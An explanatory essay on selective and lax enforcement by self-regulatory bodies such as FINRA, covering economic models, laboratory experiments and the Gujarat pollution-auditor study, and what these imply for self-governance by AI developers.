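# Selective enforcement in self-regulating industries and what it predicts for AI safety

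## What self-regulation and selective enforcement are

Self-regulation is an arrangement in which an industry, or a single company, writes rules for its own conduct and enforces them itself. Stockbrokers, advertisers, chemical manufacturers and nuclear plant operators have all regulated themselves this way. The people who know a trade best supervise it, and the trade pays for the supervision. But enforcement then puts the enforcer's own income at risk, because it can mean fining a firm whose fees fund the enforcer or banning a customer. This problem is now urgent in artificial intelligence because AI companies wrote many of the safety rules that apply to them.

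Lawyers tend to use "self-regulation" more narrowly. In *Self-Regulation*, Ogus (1997) uses it to mean a collective constraint on an industry that does not come directly from government, which excludes standards that a firm's managers set for their own firm. The wider sense is more useful for AI because individual companies set so many of the rules for themselves.

### From voluntary codes to binding rules

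Ogus classifies self-regulation by its autonomy from government and its legal force. Some groups keep their rules entirely private, while others need a minister or public authority to approve theirs. Breaking a rule may bring a legal penalty, only a social penalty such as ostracism, or no penalty. A group can rank high on one measure and low on the other. Ogus cites diamond traders as a group that keeps order among its members without the state.

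An Australian government taskforce that took evidence in 1999 found most of this range of self-regulation in the country's consumer markets. The Australian Treasury's *Types of self-regulation in consumer markets in Australia* describes schemes ranging from information campaigns, to a jewellery trade code with remedies such as refunds and corrective advertising, to an insurance code that the law required certain insurers to join. Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, describes a similar range for AI, from voluntary codes to organisations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and sanctions.

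A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for firms in that industry. The strongest version works under a government agency. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, lists its main features as compulsory membership, industry funding and an agency that can direct or veto what the SRO does.

Thomas's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms. It has about 3,200 member firms, and a brokerage cannot trade securities without joining. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA's rules, budget and governance, and hears appeals from its decisions. A further appeal goes to federal court.

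Most of FINRA's money comes from the firms it polices. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), regulatory fees supplied 60% of its $1.66 billion in operating revenue. Some of these fees rise with trading volume and the industry's revenues, so FINRA earns more when brokers do. In 2025 its board approved $150 million in rebates to members. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* states that the operating budget assumes zero fines and that staff pay does not depend on them. This removes a motive for punishing firms too much but does not address any motive for leniency. Compulsory membership helps limit leniency because a broker that dislikes a ruling cannot take its fees elsewhere and keep trading.

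Members also help run the organisation. FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. Public governors must have no material business relationship with a broker or an SRO, and FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires that they outnumber the industry governors. The current chair comes from a member firm, Raymond James Financial. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, mid-size firms elect one and large firms elect three. There are more than 2,900 small firms and only about 150 large ones, according to figures in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026), so a large firm's vote carries nearly twenty times the weight of a small firm's.

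Critics disagree about how much control the industry still has over FINRA. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, argued that FINRA is no longer a true SRO, as its predecessors were. But PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, complained in its *FINRA Governance Review* that many public governors arrive after long careers in the securities industry. That complaint has some basis in the present board, whose public governors include a former chief financial officer of the brokerage Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, though also two former directors of an SEC division. People from the industry also help judge cases. According to FINRA's *Sanction Guidelines*, a hearing panel consists of a hearing officer and two people who work, or once worked, for member firms.

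Advertising self-regulators often have much less enforcement power. In the Australian scheme that the taskforce examined, advertisers took part voluntarily and did not have to follow the advertising board's rulings. Such a body depends heavily on outside backing. Ogus reports research in which advertising self-regulators became aggressive only when they saw a threat of public intervention, and other researchers saw the same thing at commodity exchanges. A government backstop is a public authority that can punish the firms or the self-regulator if the self-regulator fails to act.

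Online platforms enforce their own rules without an industry body. A company such as Meta or Google publishes rules on what users may post and what advertisers may promote. It searches for breaches with software and human reviewers, then removes the material or closes the account. The same company writes the rules, decides the cases and earns money from the advertisers.

### Three arrangements and their AI counterparts

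These examples differ in who enforces against whom, and the difference changes what enforcement costs.

In one form of self-regulation, an industry organisation enforces rules against the firms that fund or govern it. FINRA is the standard example. The closest equivalent for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, is the Frontier Model Forum. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Forum in April 2026. The Forum coordinates risk management among its members, but it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body modelled on FINRA but without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*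 (Stan, 2026).

In firm-over-customers self-regulation, a company such as a platform enforces its rules against the users or advertisers who bring it revenue. AI companies do this when they ban certain uses of their models, such as help with cyberattacks, and close the accounts of customers who break the ban. Closing a paying account costs the company a little revenue, and can cost it a lot if the customer is a large business.

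A company can also enforce its own rules against itself. The main AI example is the safety framework, a frontier developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Many of these promises are voluntary commitments, which no law requires the company to make. Enforcement can mean delaying or cancelling the company's own product while competitors release theirs, and outsiders may never learn that a model might have crossed a threshold. A finding about stockbrokers therefore does not automatically apply to a developer deciding whether to hold back its own model.

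### Selective enforcement and its neighbours

Selective enforcement means treating violations of similar seriousness differently because of something commercially relevant, such as the violator's size or revenue. More precisely, let *p*(*s*, *e*, *c*) be the probability that a violation brings a given penalty, where *s* is its seriousness, *e* is the evidence that a diligent search would turn up, and *c* is the violator's commercial position. Enforcement is selective if *p* changes with *c* while *s* and *e* stay fixed. The definition of *e* assumes a diligent search because an enforcer can favour its biggest members by barely investigating them, which leaves it with weak evidence against them.

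Selective enforcement doesn't have to be intentional. If a platform's reviewers hesitate to ban large advertisers because a mistaken ban would cause an internal row, the platform is enforcing its rules selectively, even if no manager decided to favour anyone.

US courts require more than this. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Busacca v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), a former brokerage president argued that FINRA had singled him out for a $30,000 fine and a six-month suspension because he had criticised it. To win, he had to show that FINRA had a discriminatory purpose and had spared people who did substantially the same thing, with equally strong evidence against them. He pointed to peers who had escaped sanction, but the record didn't show what they had done, and he lost. The court added that "mere unevenness" does not make a sanction invalid. Selective enforcement in the economic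 sense can therefore be common while successful legal claims are rare, because a sanctioned person seldom has access to anyone else's file.

Lax enforcement is a separate failing, which means enforcing less than the protected public would choose, whether or not all violators are treated alike. In the notation, *p* is too low, and it may be equally low for everyone. An SRO that never punishes anyone is lax but not selective. Enforcement can also be selective without being lax, as when an SRO punishes large firms as the public would wish and small firms twice as hard.

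Reasonable priority-setting is harder to distinguish from selective enforcement, because no enforcer can pursue everything. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-20* (2022) named compliance with money-laundering rules as a priority and set separate fine ranges for small firms and for mid-size or large ones. For some of the most serious violations, it removed the upper limit for mid-size and large firms, where the highest recommended range had previously ended at $310,000. Read literally, such a scale treats like violations differently because of firm size. But a fine that would ruin a ten-person brokerage may be trivial for a bank, so equal deterrence can require unequal fines. FINRA also published the scale, which is harsher on its most commercially important members. It usually helps to ask whether an enforcer with no money at stake would draw the same distinction.

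That question does not settle everything. Cases against large firms can take longer and face better lawyers, so an honest enforcer on a tight budget might bring more cases against small firms because it can finish more of them. But the large firm's wealth still protects it, and its customers go unprotected whatever the enforcer's motive. It seems better to count this enforcement as selective and leave the motive open.

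Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. They hold that proving capture requires a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in regulation away from it, and industry action that plausibly caused the shift. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough. Capture can produce selective enforcement, but it can also produce rules that keep out competitors, or leniency towards everyone. Selective enforcement can also arise without any lobbying, as with the nervous reviewers.

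Some writers think the distinction does not hold for self-regulators. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset". The remark is a fair warning about incentives, but it does not establish what any particular body did. Carpenter and Moss separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where regulation still does some net good. Proof that an SRO favours its largest members would therefore not by itself show that the public would benefit from abolishing it.

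### Where the differences arise

The most familiar differences in enforcement are between targets, such as large and small firms. An enforcer can also discriminate by rule, for instance by policing paperwork strictly while ignoring the one requirement that would reduce its members' sales. Or it can vary its effort over time, easing off when a profitable product is about to launch. But a decline in enforcement is selective only if commercial considerations drove it. FINRA's disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's analysis in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Either softer policy or better conduct could explain that drop.

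Discrimination can occur at any stage of enforcement, from detection and investigation to sanction and publication. In 2025 FINRA conducted 970 risk-based examinations of firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations for cause. It suspended four firms and expelled one. It also expanded its Rapid Remediation Program, which helps firms resolve potentially systemic problems informally instead of through a later formal review. This may well protect investors sooner, but problems resolved informally are not counted as formal actions. If large firms used the programme more than small ones, their disciplinary record would therefore improve with no change in their conduct.

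### Why sanction counts mislead

An enforcer can sanction the same number of violations by large and small firms and still enforce its rules unequally. Suppose large firms commit 100 violations in a year and small firms commit 20, and the enforcer sanctions 10 of each. The sanction rate is then 10% for large firms and 50% for small ones, so a violation by a small firm is five times as likely to be penalized.

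The totals also conceal where the leniency occurred. Here are two ways in which the large firms could have ended up with their 10 sanctions:

| | Small firms | Large firms, leniency at sanction | Large firms, leniency at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 16 | 80 | 16 |
| Investigated | 12 | 60 | 12 |
| Sanctioned | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle column, the enforcer finds and investigates violations by large and small firms at the same rate, but lets most of the large firms' violations go unpunished. An auditor with access to the case files would notice this. In the right-hand column, the enforcer hardly looks at large firms but handles any violations it finds there exactly as it handles small firms', so the same auditor would find nothing wrong.

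Even correct rates wouldn't settle the question, because the small firms' violations might have been more serious. But the rates usually can't be calculated, because the 100 and the 20 are unknown. Those numbers depend on the violation rate, which is the share of conduct that breaks a rule, whether or not anyone detects it. Firms have reasons to hide their breaches, and enforcers find fewer of them when they search less.

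Executives of small brokerage firms have long said that FINRA goes after businesses without the resources or clout to fight back. InvestmentNews reported that the law firm CSG Law counted 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, up 27% from the year before, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30%. CSG Law also put the rise since 2020 at more than 90%, but FINRA disputes that figure and says the true increase was far more modest. Agreement on the count would not settle whether FINRA treated small firms more harshly or they broke more rules. The 103 actions come to between three and four for every hundred small firms, but telling the two explanations apart would require a rate per violation. Lisa Colone of CSG Law, a former chief counsel of FINRA's enforcement department, allowed that there could be legitimate reasons for the increase.

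Researchers have several ways to work around not knowing how many violations occurred, each with drawbacks. Economists can assume a violation rate in a model and work out how a self-regulator would respond. Experimenters can create the violations themselves, so they know how many there were. Government investigators can compel a self-regulator to hand over files and recordings, which sometimes reveal breaches that it knew about and did not act on. Statisticians who have only disciplinary records can compare the penalties for similar-looking misconduct, but this misses misconduct that never entered the records. In advertising, outsiders can collect a sample of advertisements and judge it against the code. Platforms sometimes estimate their own violation rates, and those estimates occasionally leak. For chemical plants and nuclear reactors, researchers can measure emissions or safety performance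 instead of violations, and compare firms inside a safety programme with firms outside it.

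## Economic models of how hard an industry body enforces

Suppose a broker invests a customer's money and reports a poor return. The customer can't tell whether the investment did badly or the broker kept part of the proceeds. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could find out by investigating, but it belongs to the brokers. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled how often an SRO would choose to investigate. They concluded that it would investigate less often than customers want, and that a threat of government enforcement would make it investigate more.

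### Why members prefer weak enforcement

In the model, the SRO first sets the penalties for fraud and the probability that it will investigate a broker, choosing both to maximise its members' welfare. Brokers then compete for customers by offering contracts that specify how broker and customer will split the proceeds. Once the returns come in, a broker who did well can report them honestly, or claim to have done badly and keep the difference.

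Penalties deter fraud only if investigations are frequent enough. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and an investigation always uncovers fraud. If the SRO investigates with probability *p*, a risk-neutral member (one who cares only about the average payoff) expects to lose 1,000*p* by cheating. The threat deters cheating when the gain is below 1,000*p*, so deterring a member who could gain 100 takes a *p* of about 0.10. At *p* = 0.06 the expected penalty is 60, so that member will cheat unless the customer makes honesty worth at least 40.

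A customer can encourage a broker to report honestly by paying a success fee when the broker reports a good result. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, call the penalty for false reporting a "whip" and the fee a "carrot". The weaker the penalty, the larger the fee has to be. The fee goes to brokers, who are the members of the self-regulatory organization (SRO), so they gain when the SRO seldom investigates.

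In this model, no broker cheats, because customers foresee the temptation and pay brokers enough to resist it. Weak enforcement therefore costs customers money through higher fees rather than through theft. Even an audit of every broker that found no fraud would not show that the self-regulatory organization (SRO) was investigating enough.

Competition can't push the fees back down, because customers know that a broker who offered to work for less would have a reason to cheat. In an earlier version of the model, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2000), in *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization*, showed that the SRO's best policy reduces competition among its members. The SRO investigates less and sets lower penalties than customers would choose. If brokers are risk neutral, control over enforcement is worth as much to them as the power to act as a monopolist.

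Members still want some enforcement, because customers will take their money elsewhere if fees are very high. The SRO investigates more when customers have better alternatives. But it can investigate less when investigations become cheaper. Customers bear the cost of investigations, so a lower cost leaves them with more to spend. The SRO can then investigate less and let its members collect some of that money through higher fees.

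Van Koten and Ortmann assign numbers to the model for a laboratory test. In their main version, an investment pays 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise, so a broker whose investment pays 200 can gain 180 by lying. An investigation costs the SRO 10. Customers have alternatives worth from 5 to 105. The payoffs below are theirs, and the fees and participation rates follow from their assumptions.

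| Share of poor reports investigated | Success fee needed for honesty | Customers who take part | Members' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

With no investigations, the fee is so large that few customers invest. At an investigation rate of 67%, which customers would choose, many invest but each pays a small fee. Members do best at a rate of 32%.

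### How a government threat changes the choice

The model then adds a government that cares about customers. The government sees how often the SRO investigates, then decides whether to investigate more brokers itself. Its investigations cost more than the SRO's because it knows less about the trade, and customers bear that cost too.

The government has a target for the total rate of investigation and makes up any shortfall. The self-regulatory organization (SRO) therefore can't hold the total below that target and can only decide who investigates. Government investigations are expensive and would drive away customers its members want to keep, so the SRO does all the investigating itself, "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement", as DeMarzo and colleagues put it. Customers benefit even though the government never investigates anyone.

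In Van Koten and Ortmann's model, when a government investigation costs 40 and the SRO investigates nobody, the government investigates 67% of poor reports and the members' payoff is 8. If the SRO investigates at its preferred rate of 32%, the government adds another 32% and the members' payoff drops from 17 to 10. If the SRO investigates 67% itself, the government stays out and members get 11, so the SRO chooses 67% by a narrow margin. In some other versions of the model, the SRO does better by investigating a little and letting the government add some. In those versions the government can choose only among three rates, so it can't make up the shortfall exactly.

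How far enforcement improves depends on how little enforcement the government would tolerate. In the earlier illustration, deterring a gain of 100 required a *p* of 0.10. If the government steps in only when *p* falls below 0.06, the SRO settles at 0.06, and gains above 60 go undeterred unless customers pay for honesty. Even yearly inspections would give the government no reason to intervene, because *p* would never fall below its threshold.

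The good outcome also depends on the government knowing how often the SRO really investigates. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, reworked the model for an SRO that can announce one rate and practise another, and found that the good outcome no longer occurs. The government makes up whatever shortfall it expects, so the SRO gains by doing less than it promised. The government anticipates this and plans to do more. The SRO ends up investigating nobody, and the government does all the investigating at a higher cost. Van Koten proposes a fairly light remedy, in which a public authority checks that the SRO carries out its announced policy and punishes it if it doesn't.

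All of this assumes that the SRO serves its members, which is debatable for some real SROs. Peirce, in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, shares the Heritage Foundation's view that FINRA is not really self-regulation. If the people who run an SRO gain from tough enforcement, or want to avoid trouble, its members' welfare is a poor guide to what it will do.

### Why an SRO might hide what it finds

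DeMarzo and colleagues assume that an SRO punishes the fraud it discovers, but it could keep quiet instead. *A repeated game of self regulation* (Núñez Errázuriz, 2000) models this possibility for services whose quality customers can't judge even after buying them. Customers in the model can't see how hard the SRO looks for fraud or how much fraud there is. They see only whether a fraud becomes public, and when one does, they buy less from the SRO's members.

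Once the SRO has found a fraud, it always does better to hide it, because exposure is certain to bring punishment and concealment does so only if the news leaks. The SRO might like to promise to expose whatever it finds, but customers have no reason to believe the promise.

Such an SRO may still have a reason to prevent fraud, because a fraud that never happens can't leak. Let *γ* be the chance that a discovered fraud leaks, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the chances that the SRO discovers fraud in a given period under low and high vigilance. Let *D* be the income it loses per period once customers turn away, and let *δ* be the weight it gives to next period's income relative to this period's. High vigilance pays only if its extra cost per period is below

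*Dγδ*(*q*₀ − *q*₁) / [1 − *δ*(1 − *γq*₀)].

When *D* = 100, *δ* = 0.9, *q*₀ = 0.5 and *q*₁ = 0.3, the SRO will pay up to about 19 per period for vigilance if 20% of discovered frauds leak, up to about 7 if 5% leak, and nothing if none leak.

The formula also requires *q*₀ to exceed *q*₁, which is far from guaranteed. A vigilant SRO catches a larger share of the frauds that occur, so it discovers fewer overall only if it deters a great many. Even when vigilance would benefit the SRO, it and its customers can remain in an outcome without vigilance. If customers expect no vigilance and pay accordingly, the SRO gains nothing by being vigilant. Núñez Errázuriz concludes that a public regulator working alongside the SRO can help, for instance by getting access to internal reports and publishing any fraud it finds there.

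Exposing fraud could instead help an SRO if customers took it as a sign of vigilance. *Does self-regulation work?* (Lima and Núñez, 2015) explains when they should. Suppose customers think the SRO is equally likely to be vigilant or lax. If a vigilant SRO has an 80% chance of detecting fraud and a lax one has a 20% chance, an exposure raises the probability that this SRO is vigilant from 50% to 80%, so the SRO is willing to expose what it finds. If the two detection rates are swapped, the same exposure lowers the probability to 20%, so the SRO covers up the fraud. A lax SRO could easily have the higher detection rate, because its members commit so much more fraud.

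*Can self regulation work?* (Nunez, 2007) found that a member can bribe a self-regulatory organization (SRO) to cover up fraud when exposing it would have improved the SRO's reputation. Even the bribed SRO produced more vigilance and less fraud than no self-regulation.

### When investigations crowd out customers' own penalties

More investigation doesn't always benefit customers, because they can discipline brokers themselves by refusing to deal with anyone who has a bad record. This costs little and requires no proof of fraud, but it can also punish honest brokers who were unlucky. An investigation costs money but penalises only real fraud.

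DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that when brokers form an SRO to run their own investigations, they can gain while customers lose, because the investigations can crowd out the penalties customers impose. For example, customers who would once have left a broker after a string of bad results may now stay because the broker has a clean disciplinary record. If so, an SRO could investigate actively, publish impressive statistics and still leave customers worse off than if it had never existed.

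### Members with leverage

These models explain lax enforcement better than selective enforcement. The brokers in the 2005 model are interchangeable, and the SRO sets one policy for all of them. An SRO has a reason for favouritism only if some members can hurt it more than others can.

Suppose two members of an SRO commit the same violation. Sanctioning either one is worth 50,000 to the SRO in public credibility and costs it 10,000 in staff time. One member pays 20,000 a year in fees and the other pays 2 million, and each has a 5% chance of leaving if sanctioned. Counting one year's fees, the SRO's expected loss from a departure is 1,000 for the small member and 100,000 for the large one. The SRO therefore expects to gain 39,000 by sanctioning the small member and lose 60,000 by sanctioning the large one.

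When membership is compulsory, as it is with FINRA, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) sanctions both large and small firms, although a large firm may still have leverage through its votes or its influence over the budget.

A firm's size can also make a sanction more likely, because a scandal at a large member does more damage to the SRO's credibility. Sanctioning that member may therefore be worth much more than 50,000 to the SRO. If it were worth 150,000, the SRO would sanction the large member too, even at the risk of losing its fees. So we can't conclude from theory alone that SROs treat large firms more leniently.

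### When firms want to police each other

A firm can suffer from its competitors' misconduct as well as its own. Barnett and King (2008) argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that when one firm's actions can harm the others, the firms share a kind of commons, such as their industry's reputation. Lenox (2004) describes in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* how American chemical companies started a joint safety programme in 1989, hoping to improve the whole industry's reputation. Nuclear plant operators have an even stronger reason to watch each other, since one accident can turn the public against every reactor.

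Suppose a firm saves 100 by skipping a precaution, and this causes an expected loss of 20 to each of the ten firms in its industry, itself included. The firm will skip the precaution because it gains 80 on net. But the other nine lose 180 between them, so they would willingly fund an SRO that could stop it, even if nobody appeals to their conscience and the government makes no threats.

Each of the nine would still like an exemption for itself, and some may not want to join. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, modelled groups of producers of differing quality and used German cooperatives that complained about each other's low standards as a historical case. They found that a regulator can create a common reputation only if the groups are not too different and if marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) is declining. Small groups and high-cost groups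 gain most. A large firm that already has a good reputation might reasonably prefer to keep its reputation separate.

Firms that share a reputation want their competitors to stop misbehaving, but they don't want the public to hear about the misconduct. So they may favour an SRO that is strict in private and says little in public. Outsiders who rely on public records would struggle to tell such an SRO from one that covers up misconduct.

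### When self-regulation beats government rules

Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, compared letting an industry write its own detailed rules with letting the government write them, and found conditions under which self-regulation leaves society better off. In their model, a legislature passes a broad law whose effects it can't fully foresee, and someone has to fill in the details once the effects become clear. The industry can do this more cheaply because it knows the business, but it will write the rules in its own favor. In either case, the government and the industry bargain over the result, and consumers have no part in the bargaining.

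Let *σ*² be the uncertainty (variance) about the law's effects, *d* the gap between the rules that producers and consumers want, and *α* the weight that the government gives to consumers, from 0 to 1. Self-regulation is better for society when

*σ*²/*d*² > *α*/2 − 3*α*²/4.

If the government weighs the two sides equally, *α* is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 1/16. Uncertainty favours self-regulation because rules that are easy to adjust are worth more when the law may turn out to be unsuitable. A sharp conflict of interest makes self-regulation less attractive. If *α* is above two-thirds, the right-hand side is negative and self-regulation is better however little uncertainty there is, because the government favours consumers so strongly that the industry's influence brings the rules closer to a fair balance.

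Grajzl and Murrell apply this to American farming. In the 1930s the government let boards of growers and handlers limit how much of a crop reached the market. Self-regulation was defensible then because this kind of farm policy was new, its effects were very uncertain, and many people thought that higher farm incomes would revive the whole economy. By the 1950s and 1960s the uncertainty had largely gone, and the schemes mostly raised farm incomes at consumers' expense. Yet there were 48 schemes by 1981, compared with the 17 set up in the 1930s, so self-regulation can apparently outlast the conditions that justified it.

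The advantage of self-regulation in this model comes entirely from the assumption that industry can adjust rules more cheaply than government can. Grajzl and Murrell also set aside whether an industry body would enforce its rules against its own members, which is the question DeMarzo and colleagues address. The two results are therefore compatible. A government could sensibly let an industry write the technical details of its rules while closely monitoring how it enforces them.

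### Predictions and the assumptions behind them

Researchers can check several of these arguments against the behaviour of real self-regulators.

| Prediction | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|
| Without a government threat, an SRO enforces less than customers would choose. | The SRO serves its members, and weak enforcement raises their income. |
| A government threat raises enforcement, but only to the level at which the government would stay out. | The government can see how much the SRO really enforces, and would act if it fell short. |
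| An SRO does less than it announces when outsiders can't check. | Nobody punishes it afterwards for the difference. |
| An SRO hides violations that it has found. | Customers punish exposure instead of taking it as a sign of vigilance. |
| Large fee-payers get lighter treatment for similar violations. | Their leverage outweighs the extra damage that their misconduct does to the SRO. |
| Firms enforce strictly against each other when the public judges them as a group. | One firm's misconduct costs the others more than enforcement does, and the SRO can stop firms from exempting themselves. |

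Only the prediction about large fee-payers concerns selective enforcement between members. Some of the evidence for the other predictions fits more than one explanation. For example, enforcement should often rise after a scandal whether members fear new laws or damage to their shared reputation. These explanations are easier to tell apart if the government later loses interest while the public is still angry. Enforcement should then fall if the threat of government action sustained it, but not if members were protecting their reputation.

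## Experiments on self-regulators and on who pays the auditor

Scandals, new laws and new managers often arrive together, so it is hard to tell why a real self-regulatory organisation (SRO) enforced its rules more or less than before. An experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest constant. In a Prague laboratory, Van Koten and Ortmann had people play an SRO and a government to test whether the threat of government investigations makes an SRO investigate more, as DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts.

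### Playing the self-regulator

The experiment had 168 participants. Half played the SRO and half the government, and they kept their roles for ten rounds while their partners changed at random. The instructions called the roles Type 1 and Type 2. In each round the SRO player chose how much to investigate, and the government player saw that choice and decided how much to add. Van Koten and Ortmann calculated how brokers and customers would react and built the results into the payoffs, so no participants played those roles.

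In the main version, which 48 people played, "low" meant investigating 32% of poor reports and "high" meant 67%. Each cell lists the SRO player's payoff, then the government player's.

| | Government adds none | Government adds low | Government adds high |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRO chooses none | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| SRO chooses low | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| SRO chooses high | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

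As in the model, the SRO player's best choice is "high", because a government player who sees "low" earns 9 instead of 7 by adding "low".

At first, fewer than half of the pairs reached the outcome the theory predicted. By the last few rounds 50–60% did, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. Government players chose their best reply more than 90% of the time in the last two rounds. SRO players, who had to work out in advance how the government would respond, made most of the mistakes.

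Van Koten and Ortmann also ran a version with a higher chance of investment success, one with six investigation rates instead of three, and one that showed the payoffs as a decision tree. The results were similar, and players learned fastest in the high-success version. But that version is poor evidence that an SRO will do all the investigating to keep the government out, because its predicted outcome was for the SRO and the government each to choose "low".

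There was also no version without a government, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the threat raised enforcement. A sceptic could object that it only tested whether people can solve a numerical puzzle. Van Koten and Ortmann reply that the payoffs represent the situation as a real SRO and government would see it. They may be right, but the payoffs were set on the assumption that weak enforcement raises members' income, and participants' choices can't confirm that.

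Van Koten also reports on 216 participants who played the game with the SRO and the government choosing at the same time, as if the government couldn't observe what the SRO was doing. He used the main version, the high-success version and the six-rate version, with 72 people in each. In the last few rounds, 75–85% of pairs reached the outcome that his model predicts, with the SRO leaving all the investigating to the government. In the main version, that outcome earned the two players 14 between them, when they could have had 24. When the government saw the SRO's choice first, no pair in the main version ended up at that outcome.

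Van Koten's proposed remedy is public checks on the SRO itself. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because no participant played an overseer. It compared a visible choice with a hidden one, and Van Koten infers that checks would make the hidden choice visible. A real overseer could miss things or arrive too late.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor hired by a company has much the same problem as an SRO, since both get their money from the firms they examine. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on those firms for money, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, so their subjects were practicing auditors and real factories.

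Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. An auditing firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

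The experiment covered all 473 factories eligible for these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

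Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the factories' auditors. These measurements provided an estimate of the violation rate that did not come from the enforcer. Enforcement records nearly always lack such an estimate.

About 44% of the re-measured readings at these factories broke the legal limit, compared with about 16% of the auditors' readings, so the auditors were hiding roughly two-thirds of the violations. For airborne particles, 59% of the re-measurements were over the limit, but 7% of the auditors' readings were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a factory passes without looking suspiciously clean, compared with 19% of the re-measurements.

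The gap was much smaller at factories under the new rules, although both groups knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters properly that day. Advance notice therefore can't explain the whole gap. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new ones, so not all of the improvement came from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

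About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real because the same factories had long records of violations.

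The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits worked here because a public authority was prepared to act on them, and they probably would not have reduced pollution otherwise.

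### Which part of the package worked

Every factory under the new rules got the whole package, so we can tell from the experiment what the package did, but there are only hints about its individual parts. The pollution that auditors reported fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay helped. But it began at all the factories under the new rules at the same time, so anything else that changed for them that season could also explain the jump. Auditors who had recently had a client re-measured also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too.

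Each part probably depended on the others. If nobody re-measured, an auditor could keep a generous fee and take a bribe as well. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. An auditor paid 24,000 rupees might not be able to afford the laboratory tests.

A later laboratory experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, partly separated the effect of a firm choosing its auditor from the effect of paying it. Participants played auditors checking suppliers' social responsibility. They saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm was good or bad and then reported which it was. In one version the firm chose and paid the auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did neither.

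Pensamiento and Valdés report in the online appendix to the experiment that auditors called the firm good 74% of the time when it had chosen and paid them, 60% when it had only paid them, and 64% when it had done neither. Firms rewarded leniency when they could. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time were the first firm's choice in 65% of cases, compared with only 34–42% for stricter auditors.

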